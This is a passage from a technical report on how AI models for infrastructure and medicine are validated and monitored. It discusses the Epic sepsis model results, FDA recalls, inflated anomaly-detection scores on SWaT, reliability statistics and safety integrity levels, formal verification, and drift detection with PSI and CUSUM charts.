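If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis but still achieved better precision than Michigan, because its false alarm rate was much lower. A hospital could not have predicted its own figures from another's results, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients.

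The new version performed better than the original at all four sites, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The comparison may favour the new version somewhat, because its alerts were live and could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the study's definition of sepsis. But sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests that any such effect was small.

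The detection rate also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The study excluded them on Epic's advice, and they made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If Michigan's excluded cases counted as misses, its detection rate would fall from 60% to about 42%.

Test results also depend on what is counted. The table counts a whole hospital encounter as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision fell to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. An operator comparing generator models faces the same problem if one vendor counts alarms by the month and another by the hour.

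External validation showed that the original model was weak, and its successor addressed some of the faults. The study did not test whether patients fared better as a result. A bad validation result also helps only if hospitals act on it. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the new version for live predictions as of August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

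### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

If validation prevents failures, more thoroughly validated products should fail less often. Medical devices allow a rough check of this because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its clearances and recalls. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not to test it prospectively on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that this process lets gaps in evidence pass from one generation of devices to the next.

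In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They sorted the devices by whether the FDA's public summary reported no clinical validation, a test on past data or a prospective trial. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty.

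This association could arise in several ways even if validation prevented no recalls. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They may sell more units, which gives defects more chances to appear. The analysis adjusted for public ownership but not for the number of units in use. Some manufacturers may also have validated their products without the FDA's summary mentioning it. And because a recall requires someone to notice the defect, a company that checks carefully for defects could have more recalls than one that doesn't.

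Better clinical testing might have caught many of the diagnostic or measurement errors that caused 109 of the recalls. Most of the other recalls involved delayed or lost functions, physical hazards or biochemical hazards. A clinical test of an algorithm's accuracy might not reveal, for example, that a component overheats.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the letter's numbers. A later study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, lists missing information on clinical studies as one of the most significant factors in recall risk. But its estimate was weaker, at 1.39 times the rate of recall, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The study also used largely the same FDA-authorised devices, so it is not an independent replication.

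These results give a power company reason to ask vendors for validation evidence, but they don't measure how many failures validation would prevent, even in medicine.

### Random detectors and the SWaT water data

Research on industrial fault detection has had a problem with its scores. Much of it uses SWaT, a dataset from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The plant ran normally for seven days, and over the next four days researchers carried out 41 attacks on it while 51 sensors and actuators recorded the effects. A detector has to distinguish the attacks from normal operation.

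Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* as 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*), with a maximum of 1. Many first apply point adjustment, a rule that counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them. They reason that one alert is enough to bring an operator to the scene.

The rule inflates scores because it multiplies correct alarms but not false ones. Suppose a detector flags 1% of moments at random, without using any sensor data. The chance that it misses all 500 moments of an attack is 0.99^500, or 0.7%, so its adjusted sensitivity is 99.3%. If attacks make up 12% of the data, as in SWaT, the detector is credited with correctly flagging 0.12 × 0.993 = 11.9% of all moments and raises false alarms in 0.88 × 0.01 = 0.9%. Its precision is then 93% and its F1 score is 0.96.

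Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), demonstrated this on real data. They compared seven published detectors with random scores, with the sensor readings themselves and with a neural network that had received no training. Some of their results for SWaT were:

| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 |
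| GDN, the best trained detector | 0.935 | 0.81 |
| USAD, another trained detector | 0.846 | 0.791 |
| Untrained neural network | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| Size of the sensor readings, no model | 0.873 | 0.781 |

Random scores beat every trained detector under point adjustment. Without the adjustment, the result for random scores dropped to 0.216, about what a detector would get by flagging every moment as an attack. Also without it, only GDN and USAD did better than the untrained network, and USAD's lead was 0.002.

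Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit for a whole attack only if the detector flags at least a chosen percentage of it. Another remedy is to subtract the score a detector would get by chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for a newer metric with the formula (score − random score) / (maximum − random score). With the F1 scores above, this formula would give GDN 0.76 without point adjustment and −1.1 with it.

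Some researchers still use the old rule, point adjustment. *DARTs* (2025), which introduces a detector for systems with many sensors, uses it for all its reported results, including those on SWaT. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule can hide poor performance. Six recent deep-learning detectors scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on SWaT with point adjustment. When each attack counted once and the detector had to catch it within the first five time steps, all six scored below 0.05. Ordinary linear regression beat them on both measures, with 0.97 and 0.16. Five steps is a very strict limit for a water plant, where an attack may take much longer to do harm, but an operator still needs to know whether an alarm will come in time.

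Newer metrics have fixed only part of the problem. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the metrics that replaced point adjustment by feeding them random scores on six benchmarks, which did not include SWaT. A single random attempt could not easily score well on any of them. But on the main benchmark of 250 data series, under the popular metric affiliation F1, the best of three random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the series. The best of 41 attempts did so on 98%. Metrics based on precision were much more resistant. Lyu recommends that researchers use those metrics and disclose how many runs they tried. Buyers could sensibly ask vendors how many runs they tried, too.

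Even a correctly calculated score on SWaT can mislead because attacks are so common in the data. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) describes a detector that caught 13,387 of 13,495 anomalous sequences (a sensitivity of 99.2%) and raised false alarms on 342 of 16,496 normal ones (2.1%), giving a precision of 97.5%. But anomalies made up 45% of this test set. With the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, precision would be about 33% if anomalies made up 1% of sequences, and under 5% if they made up 0.1%.

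*ASTRO* (2026) includes a more practical check of its detector, which had achieved an F1 score of 0.99 on SWaT. When the researchers ran it on 496,800 time steps of entirely normal operation, it raised false alarms on about 20,000 of them, or 4%. At that rate, a working plant would have almost an hour of false alarms a day.

The attacks in SWaT may also be too easy to detect. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) found in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* that at least one sensor departed from its own recent normal range in each of the 35 labelled stretches of attack. A good score on SWaT therefore can't show that a detector would notice a subtler fault, such as a pump and a flow meter whose readings are each plausible but contradict each other.

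These findings concern published research, and none of the studies tracked a detector in use at a working waterworks. Still, they give buyers good reason to disregard an F1 score unless the vendor explains how the score treats long events and how often faults occurred in the test data.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions that come with the system. Like the data rules in Article 10, these duties do not apply to infrastructure yet.

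Robustness here means that a system should withstand errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in service, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. The cybersecurity duties cover attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

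The article sets no minimum accuracy and does not prescribe a metric, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A supplier could therefore declare only overall accuracy, which is a poor measure when faults are rare. The Act also lets providers of most infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. A buyer that wants the sensitivity and false alarm rate at its own plant, measured on data the supplier has never seen, will have to ask for them in the contract.

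## How much a failure-free test record proves

If a vendor reports that its model has never failed a test, how much this proves depends on the number of tests. A short calculation shows the most it can prove.

Suppose the operator wants the generator model to shut the machine down whenever a dangerous fault develops. Each such fault is a demand on the model, and the model fails if it doesn't respond. If it fails each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a given value of *p* at 95% confidence, the operator needs enough demands to bring that chance down to 5%:

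(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact formula gives 299 failure-free demands to support a failure probability below 1%, and 2,995 to support one below 0.1%. If the model fails once during testing, the first figure rises to 473.

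A model that fails at least 1% of demands has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 of them without a failure. The 95% describes this property of the test, not the probability that the model's failure rate is below 1%.

The organisation in the generator example has records of six failures. If the model detected all six, the formula shows only that it probably misses fewer than 39% of failures. In the previous section's fleet of 100 generators, which develops one fault a month on average, collecting 299 real demands would take about 25 years.

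For a system that runs continuously, the equivalent measure is a failure rate λ per hour. The chance of no failures in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), so the operator needs about 3/λ failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ. Showing that the rate is below one failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours, or 342 years on one unit.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) that set how reliable a safety function must be. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises, such as a trip that cuts off the steam when a turbine spins too fast. The more risk a function has to remove, the higher the level it needs.

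Each level sets a target probability of dangerous failure per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and a target rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or continuously. The table also gives the failure-free record needed to support the least demanding figure in each band at 95% confidence.

| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Failures per hour | Failure-free years on one unit |
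|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 |

Six detected failures would not support even SIL 1. SIL targets also count only dangerous failures, so a model could meet its target while shutting down healthy generators every week.

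Manufacturers can use the failure rates of components to calculate how often hardware will wear out, so they don't normally run a system for centuries to reach these levels. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so IEC 61508 instead prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter at higher levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

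### The 1993 arguments against relying on tests

Two papers explain why. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

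In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to see a failure in a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. The system's mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

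Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't close the gap, because the faults that occur most often show up first and the rest take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second, the chance of system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸, provided the versions fail independently. Without independence, it could be as high as 1%. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they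 would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the next one fail. The same would probably apply to three neural networks trained on the same six generator failures.

Neither paper shows that software is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention that US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have justified confidence in that level of reliability before years of use. Many infrastructure functions also have much easier reliability targets than aircraft, and testing can be enough to show that a system meets a target of one failure in 100 demands.

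### Why an AI model's record counts for less

The zero-failure formula assumes that *p* stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that a changing *p* would require even more testing. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, adopted unchanged in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes how *p* can change with AI. For example, a plant might replace a sensor with a variant with a different bias voltage, so the model receives data unlike those it learned from. The report accepts statistical bounds on a model's errors, on the key assumption that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in service.

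The bound can be far too low if the tests don't represent real demands. Suppose a model passes 2,995 tests, all at steady load, but 10% of real demands come during start-up. The model could still fail every start-up demand. Its true failure probability would then be at least 10%, or 100 times the 0.1% bound.

Tests on AI are also often not independent. If the 2,995 readings come from ten breakdowns, they count as roughly ten trials, which support only the claim that the failure probability is below 26%.

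Retraining is a further problem because the new model has no test record of its own. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix to ordinary software could increase the failure rate without limit, so engineers need a long failure-free run after each fix to be confident in it. Changes to a neural network are also harder to confine. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others. Suppose the fleet of 100 generators runs continuously and the operator retrains its model every month. Each version collects about 73,000 machine-hours, but demonstrating SIL 1's hourly failure rate takes 300,000, so no version would run long enough to demonstrate even the lowest level from its own record. The old record still has some value if the new model behaves much like the old one, but the operator would need evidence of that.

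### Adding prior evidence

One reply is that engineers know more about a system than its test results. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge, expressed as a prior probability, with those results.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider the case with no useful prior knowledge. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 failure-free hours has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. Strong prior evidence improves these odds, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that evidence rather than on the test. An engineer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million must essentially have believed it beforehand.

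A model that fails one demand in 20 has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 demands without failure. The chance is 90% for a model that fails one in 1,000, and 99% for a model that fails one in 10,000. A clean record of 100 demands is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 20, but does little to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

The prior could come from the vendor's earlier products. If all ten of them met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. That calculation assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity for software. Even the same AI model can perform very differently in different places, as the Epic sepsis model did across hospitals. Prior evidence can reduce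 the testing needed for a modest target, but a very high target still requires most of its testing.

### Simulating rare events

Simulation is already a normal test stage, and it can also produce rare events far more often than they occur at a plant. Suppose one demand in 1,000 involves a sudden short circuit on the grid. Among 2,995 real demands, the operator would expect about three such cases. A simulator can generate 2,995 short circuits, and if the model handles them all, its failure probability in a short circuit is below 0.1%. Short circuits then add less than one in a million to the overall failure probability. The operator still needs separate evidence for the other 999 in every 1,000 demands.

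Faster testing also helps, especially for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check the 10⁻⁹ target in about 1.3 years. A generator model that produces one score a day might be tested this quickly. But they caution that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that testers also need time to check each answer.

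Checking is easy in a simulator because the engineers know which fault they introduced. But the bound applies only to the simulated generator, and more runs will not reveal a failure that the simulator omits. The estimate that short circuits make up one demand in 1,000 also needs a source, usually the plant's own records.

### Proving what a neural network will do

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether. It uses mathematics to prove that a model has a stated property for every input in a given range.

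Take a very small network that calculates a score from bearing temperature *T*, in °C, and vibration *V*, in mm/s, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds 3:

score = max(0, 0.1*T* − 8) + max(0, 0.5*V* − 2)

Suppose the operator wants an alarm whenever *T* is between 100 and 120 and *V* is between 7 and 12. Both terms increase with their inputs, so the lowest score in this range is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, at *T* = 100 and *V* = 7. The network will therefore raise an alarm for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. But if the vibration sensor gets stuck at zero while the bearing is at 100°C, the score is 2 and the network raises no alarm. This doesn't contradict the proof, which only covers values of *V* between 7 and 12.

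Larger networks are harder to verify because each "max" can be in either of two states, so 50 of them allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Verification software has to rule out most of these without checking each one.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues did this for electricity grids in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). Their neural networks predicted the cheapest way to divide generation among power stations, a calculation that grid operators repeat constantly. On test grids of up to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), the researchers proved the most that the predictions could exceed the grid's limits for any demand within a set range. The proven worst cases were up to about ten times as bad as the worst ones found by conventional sampling, so a test record alone would have greatly understated how far the predictions could exceed the limits.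 The proven worst cases often lay at the edge of the training range, and training on a wider range reduced them.

A proof is the strongest of these replies, because it can replace any number of tests of the same property. But proving a limit on the size of an error doesn't prove that the grid is safe. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Such a description is harder to write for machine learning, which developers often use when they can't specify exactly what the system should do. They can easily specify that output must stay below a line's capacity, but nobody has an equation for when a bearing is about to fail. In 2024, TR 5469 described extending such guarantees to large networks as a remaining challenge.

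### Asking less of the model

The operator can also design the plant to tolerate a less reliable model. Littlewood and Strigini cite a draft guideline for British nuclear power that barred claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

Suppose the generator model controls the load and makes a dangerous error at most once a year, and an independent, non-AI trip fails to catch at most one such error in 1,000. Dangerous errors would then get past both about once in 1,000 years. Showing by tests that the model alone was that reliable would take 3,000 failure-free machine-years, or 30 years for the fleet of 100. Supporting a rate of one error a year takes only three machine-years, which the fleet completes in 11 days. (Eleven days in summer would not cover winter conditions,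 so a real trial should last longer.)

The trip needs evidence too, but a simple device made of familiar components is much easier to assess than a neural network. The multiplication is also valid only if the model and the trip fail independently. If both read the same faulty sensor, they may fail together.

Putting limits around a model reduces its performance somewhat. TR 5469 notes that if the limits are too tight, the model's behaviour just mimics the limiter, and the operator loses the benefit of using AI. Limits are still the most practical response for most operators, because they reduce the amount of evidence needed instead of relying on a cleverer way to obtain it.

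### The state of functional-safety standards for AI

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with safety functions like the trip. TR 5469 notes that the field's mature standards do not cover AI and some explicitly forbid it. It offers a classification based on how a system uses AI and how well existing methods can check that AI, rather than a set of requirements.

The usage levels run from A to D. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the trip has to act. At level D, it is isolated and has no effect on the safety function. A generator model that only suggests maintenance dates could be at level C or D, depending on whether its advice affects how often the trip has to act.

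The other scale has three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, which might include a simple formula whose values an engineer set by hand. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk of Class III enough. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. The scheme has no accepted way to use Class III technology at levels A to C, so a network that nobody can adequately check belongs at level D. The scheme also assumes that models at levels A to C do not continue learning in service.

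The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to go further, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, as a document to use together with existing functional-safety standards. Under ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, dated September 2025, the drafts were to go to ballot within 12 months and be published within 36. The committee would then discuss a second edition, which might become a full International Standard. Part 3 was still a committee draft when comments closed on April 11, 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

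The 36 months end in September 2028, nine months after the EU AI Act's duties for infrastructure safety components begin to apply. Unless the series appears well before then, suppliers will have to justify the reliability of those components without it.

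## Monitoring a model in service and falling back when it fails

A model that passed all its tests can become less accurate in use if the plant changes after the test data is recorded. This loss of accuracy is called drift. Operators need a way to notice it and a way to keep the plant running safely without the model.

### Why a validated model gets worse

Sometimes the inputs change. If a utility runs the generator harder to make up for a closed power station, the bearings will be hotter than they were in the training data. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs look normal. If the maintenance team switches to a grease that keeps a worn bearing cool until just before it seizes, a model that relies on rising temperatures will miss the next failure because every reading is in the usual range.

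Ageing and replaced equipment can cause either kind of change. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe examples from live cooling plants in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Chillers lost capacity over months as scale and dirt built up, then recovered as soon as someone cleaned them. Temperature sensors drifted out of calibration, and their readings jumped when technicians recalibrated them. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, mentions that even switching laboratory hardware in a hospital can make a model's predictions fail.

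The vendor may also change the model itself, so that the same readings produce a different score. CISA advises operators to have vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. An operator could also use the contract to require notice of every update and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

### The monitoring loop

Monitoring starts with a timestamped log of the model's inputs and outputs. CISA also recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of staff or other software. The log should include the model's version number.

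Software then compares inputs and scores from recent days or weeks with a baseline from when the operator accepted the model, whereas the live checks test one input at a time. Once outcomes are known, the software also compares them with the predictions. If either comparison shows a difference above a set threshold, the software alerts a named person, who investigates. If the model has to be changed, the operator validates it again before relying on it.

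### Comparing distributions with the population stability index

Banks have long needed to monitor models before the outcomes are known. A credit model predicts whether a customer will default, which usually means missing three payments within 12 months, so a bank has to wait a year to check its predictions. In the meantime, banks check whether their current customers resemble those in the model's development data, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*.

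The most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides a variable into bands and compares the current share of cases in each band, *P*, with the share in the development data, *q*:

PSI = sum over all bands of (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* / *q*)

Here is the calculation for the generator's bearing temperature, with invented readings:

| Bearing temperature | Training data (*q*) | Last month (*P*) | Contribution to PSI |
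|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60°C | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 60–70°C | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 70–80°C | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Above 80°C | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.243 |

Under a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The generator's PSI of 0.243 counts as a small change, although the share of readings above 80°C has risen from 10% to 25%.

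Du Pisanie and colleagues criticise the rule because it ignores the sample size and the number of bands. If the month's 720 hourly readings were independent, the PSI in this example would exceed about 0.011 by chance in only one month out of 20, so 0.243 would be overwhelming evidence of a change. Neighbouring hours are not independent, so the real threshold is higher than 0.011. With one reading a day, there is a 4% chance that a month has no readings in the hottest band even if nothing has changed, which would make the PSI infinite.

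The operator cannot tell from a high PSI alone why the readings changed. The month may have been unusually hot, which the operator can check by comparing it with the same month in earlier years. Or the bearing may be starting to fail, in which case the model should respond to the hotter readings.

### Tracking gradual change with a CUSUM chart

A control chart follows one measurement over time and triggers an alert when it departs from its normal behaviour. For predictive maintenance, CISA suggests using this kind of statistical process control on the model's outputs. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is good at finding small, lasting shifts because it adds up deviations that would be unremarkable individually:

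*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *μ* − *k*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the latest value, *μ* is the normal average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. The chart triggers an alert when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common choice for *k* and four standard deviations for *h*.

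Suppose the generator's risk score normally averages 20 out of 100 over a week, with a standard deviation of 4. Then *k* is 2 and *h* is 16:

| Week | Average risk score | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 | 26 | 9 |
| 6 | 25 | 12 |
| 7 | 27 | 17 (alert) |

No single week is two standard deviations above normal, but the chart triggers an alert in week 7. A second sum, with *μ* − *x*ᵢ in place of *x*ᵢ − *μ*, detects downward shifts. These may be more dangerous for the generator, because a model whose scores are falling may have stopped recognising faults.

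Operators choose *h* by deciding how many false alerts they can tolerate. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes the usual measure, the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alert when nothing has changed. For independent, normally distributed scores, a two-sided chart with the settings above has an average run length of 168. Operators checking one generator weekly would get a false alert about every three years. With 100 generators, each with its own chart, they would get 31 a year. Raising *h* to five standard deviations reduces this to 11 a year, but the chart then takes 10.4 weeks on average, instead of 8.4, to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

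Staff have to investigate each false alert, and if an alert automatically turns the model off, the plant also loses a working model for a time. Staff may also stop paying attention, as Meta's engineers did when they silenced their data alerts. Tests on clinical models suggest that no single setting avoids the trade-off between false alerts and missed drift. *KAISEN* (2026) introduced drift at a known time and charted a measure of fairness between patient groups. It tried three limits, from four to eight standard deviations, and each missed the drift in at least one of the 48 runs. It recommends no default, and says that a principled choice requires setting a target false-alarm rate in advance and calibrating the chart on data from the population where the model is used.

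### What late and missing outcomes hide

The PSI and a chart of risk scores could both miss the problem with the new grease, because the temperatures and scores could look normal. The operator could detect it only from outcomes, and can't confirm a prediction of "no failure within 30 days" until the 30 days are over.

Failures are also too rare to reveal a change quickly. Suppose a fleet has one fault a month and the model's detection rate falls from 90% to 50%. The operator investigates if the model misses at least two of the six faults in half a year. This rule has an 11% chance of failing to flag the degraded model, and an 11% chance of flagging a model that still detects 90% of faults.

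Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a part replaced preventively would have failed, which also makes these replacements hard to label in training data. Technicians can at least examine the bearings they remove, but nobody examines the machines without alarms. Random inspections of those machines would help, but at the error rates in the earlier validation example, only about one in 940 machine-months without an alarm contains a missed fault.

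Radiology departments have a quicker substitute. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, suggests comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's final report. This comparison is only as reliable as the radiologist's judgement, which the AI may have influenced.

Monitoring a model's inputs is useful even when operators quickly learn whether its outputs were correct. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three methods of detecting changes in data on real medical images, including X-rays affected by the emergence of COVID-19. Monitoring the model's performance alone was a poor way to detect these changes, and how well the three methods worked depended heavily on sample size.

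### Finding the cause and validating again

The person who receives an alert can start by rerunning the original test data through the model. If the scores differ from those at acceptance, the software or the model has changed. If they match, the cause is more likely in the plant or its sensors, and the maintenance log is a good place to look. A faulty sensor needs to be repaired, because retraining the model instead would teach it to expect the fault.

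If the operator retrains the model, it should test the new version on data that neither version has seen, then run it in shadow mode beside the old one. The operator should keep the old version available to restore. It should follow the same process for planned changes, without waiting for an alert. The radiology societies suggest recording the characteristics of the input data when a department accepts a model, then re-evaluating the model when relevant ones change.

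### Electricity forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

The lockdowns of 2020 tested many models that forecast electricity demand. Grid operators need these forecasts because they can store little electricity. Their models had learned from years of ordinary workdays and weekends. When France closed non-essential businesses that March, demand fell, and the weekday pattern of demand began to resemble that of a Saturday.

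Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured the effect on the type of model that EDF, the main French electricity provider and their employer, used as its lead forecasting tool. They then tested versions that updated themselves as new data arrived. The average percentage errors were:

| Model | September 1 to March 15 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
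|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Self-updating model | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Self-updating model set to expect a break on March 16 | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model's error more than tripled in the first month of the lockdown, and experts had to correct its forecasts by hand. The lockdown was obvious without a drift detector, and setting the self-updating model to expect a break made it adapt faster and cut its error from 3.66% to 2.73%. A crude model that treated every day as a Saturday had an error of 6.09% in the first month, but it improved the combined forecast because it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much.

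These tests used past data, with actual temperatures in place of weather forecasts, so errors in live use would probably have been higher. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports that adding data on people's movements as an input also improved the accuracy of day-ahead forecasts, by roughly 25% to 40%.

Adapting a model to new conditions can also make its forecasts worse if the change is temporary. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024), year-ahead forecasts made in the spring of 2020 extrapolated the lockdown's low demand and stayed unrealistically low for much of the following year. An operator who retrains after an alert therefore has to judge how long the new conditions will last, which the recent data can't show.

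### Drift detection in hospitals and mobile networks

More recent studies have tested whether automatically detecting data shifts improves a model. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death within two weeks. Their detector compared the model's outputs on recent patients with its outputs on earlier ones, so it did not require data on which patients had died.

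The detector found some changes that staff might not have expected to matter. Changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests caused a detectable shift, while a heart test upgrade at two other hospitals did not. Detection also depended on the length of the period compared. A comparison covering the whole pandemic period found no shift, but 14-day windows revealed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave.

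Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. Longer training periods made the model forget what it had learned earlier. The team simulated this on past records, so they could show that predictions improved but could not test whether deaths or treatment errors would fall.

Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) found in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* that monitoring can reduce the measured error and still make the service worse. They simulated AI that estimates how a radio signal becomes distorted on its way to a mobile-network base station. The monitoring system withholds some known reference signals from the model and checks how well the model reconstructs them, which gives almost immediate feedback. A CUSUM detector met its target for false alarms in 113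 of 135 cases, and in 128 after better calibration.

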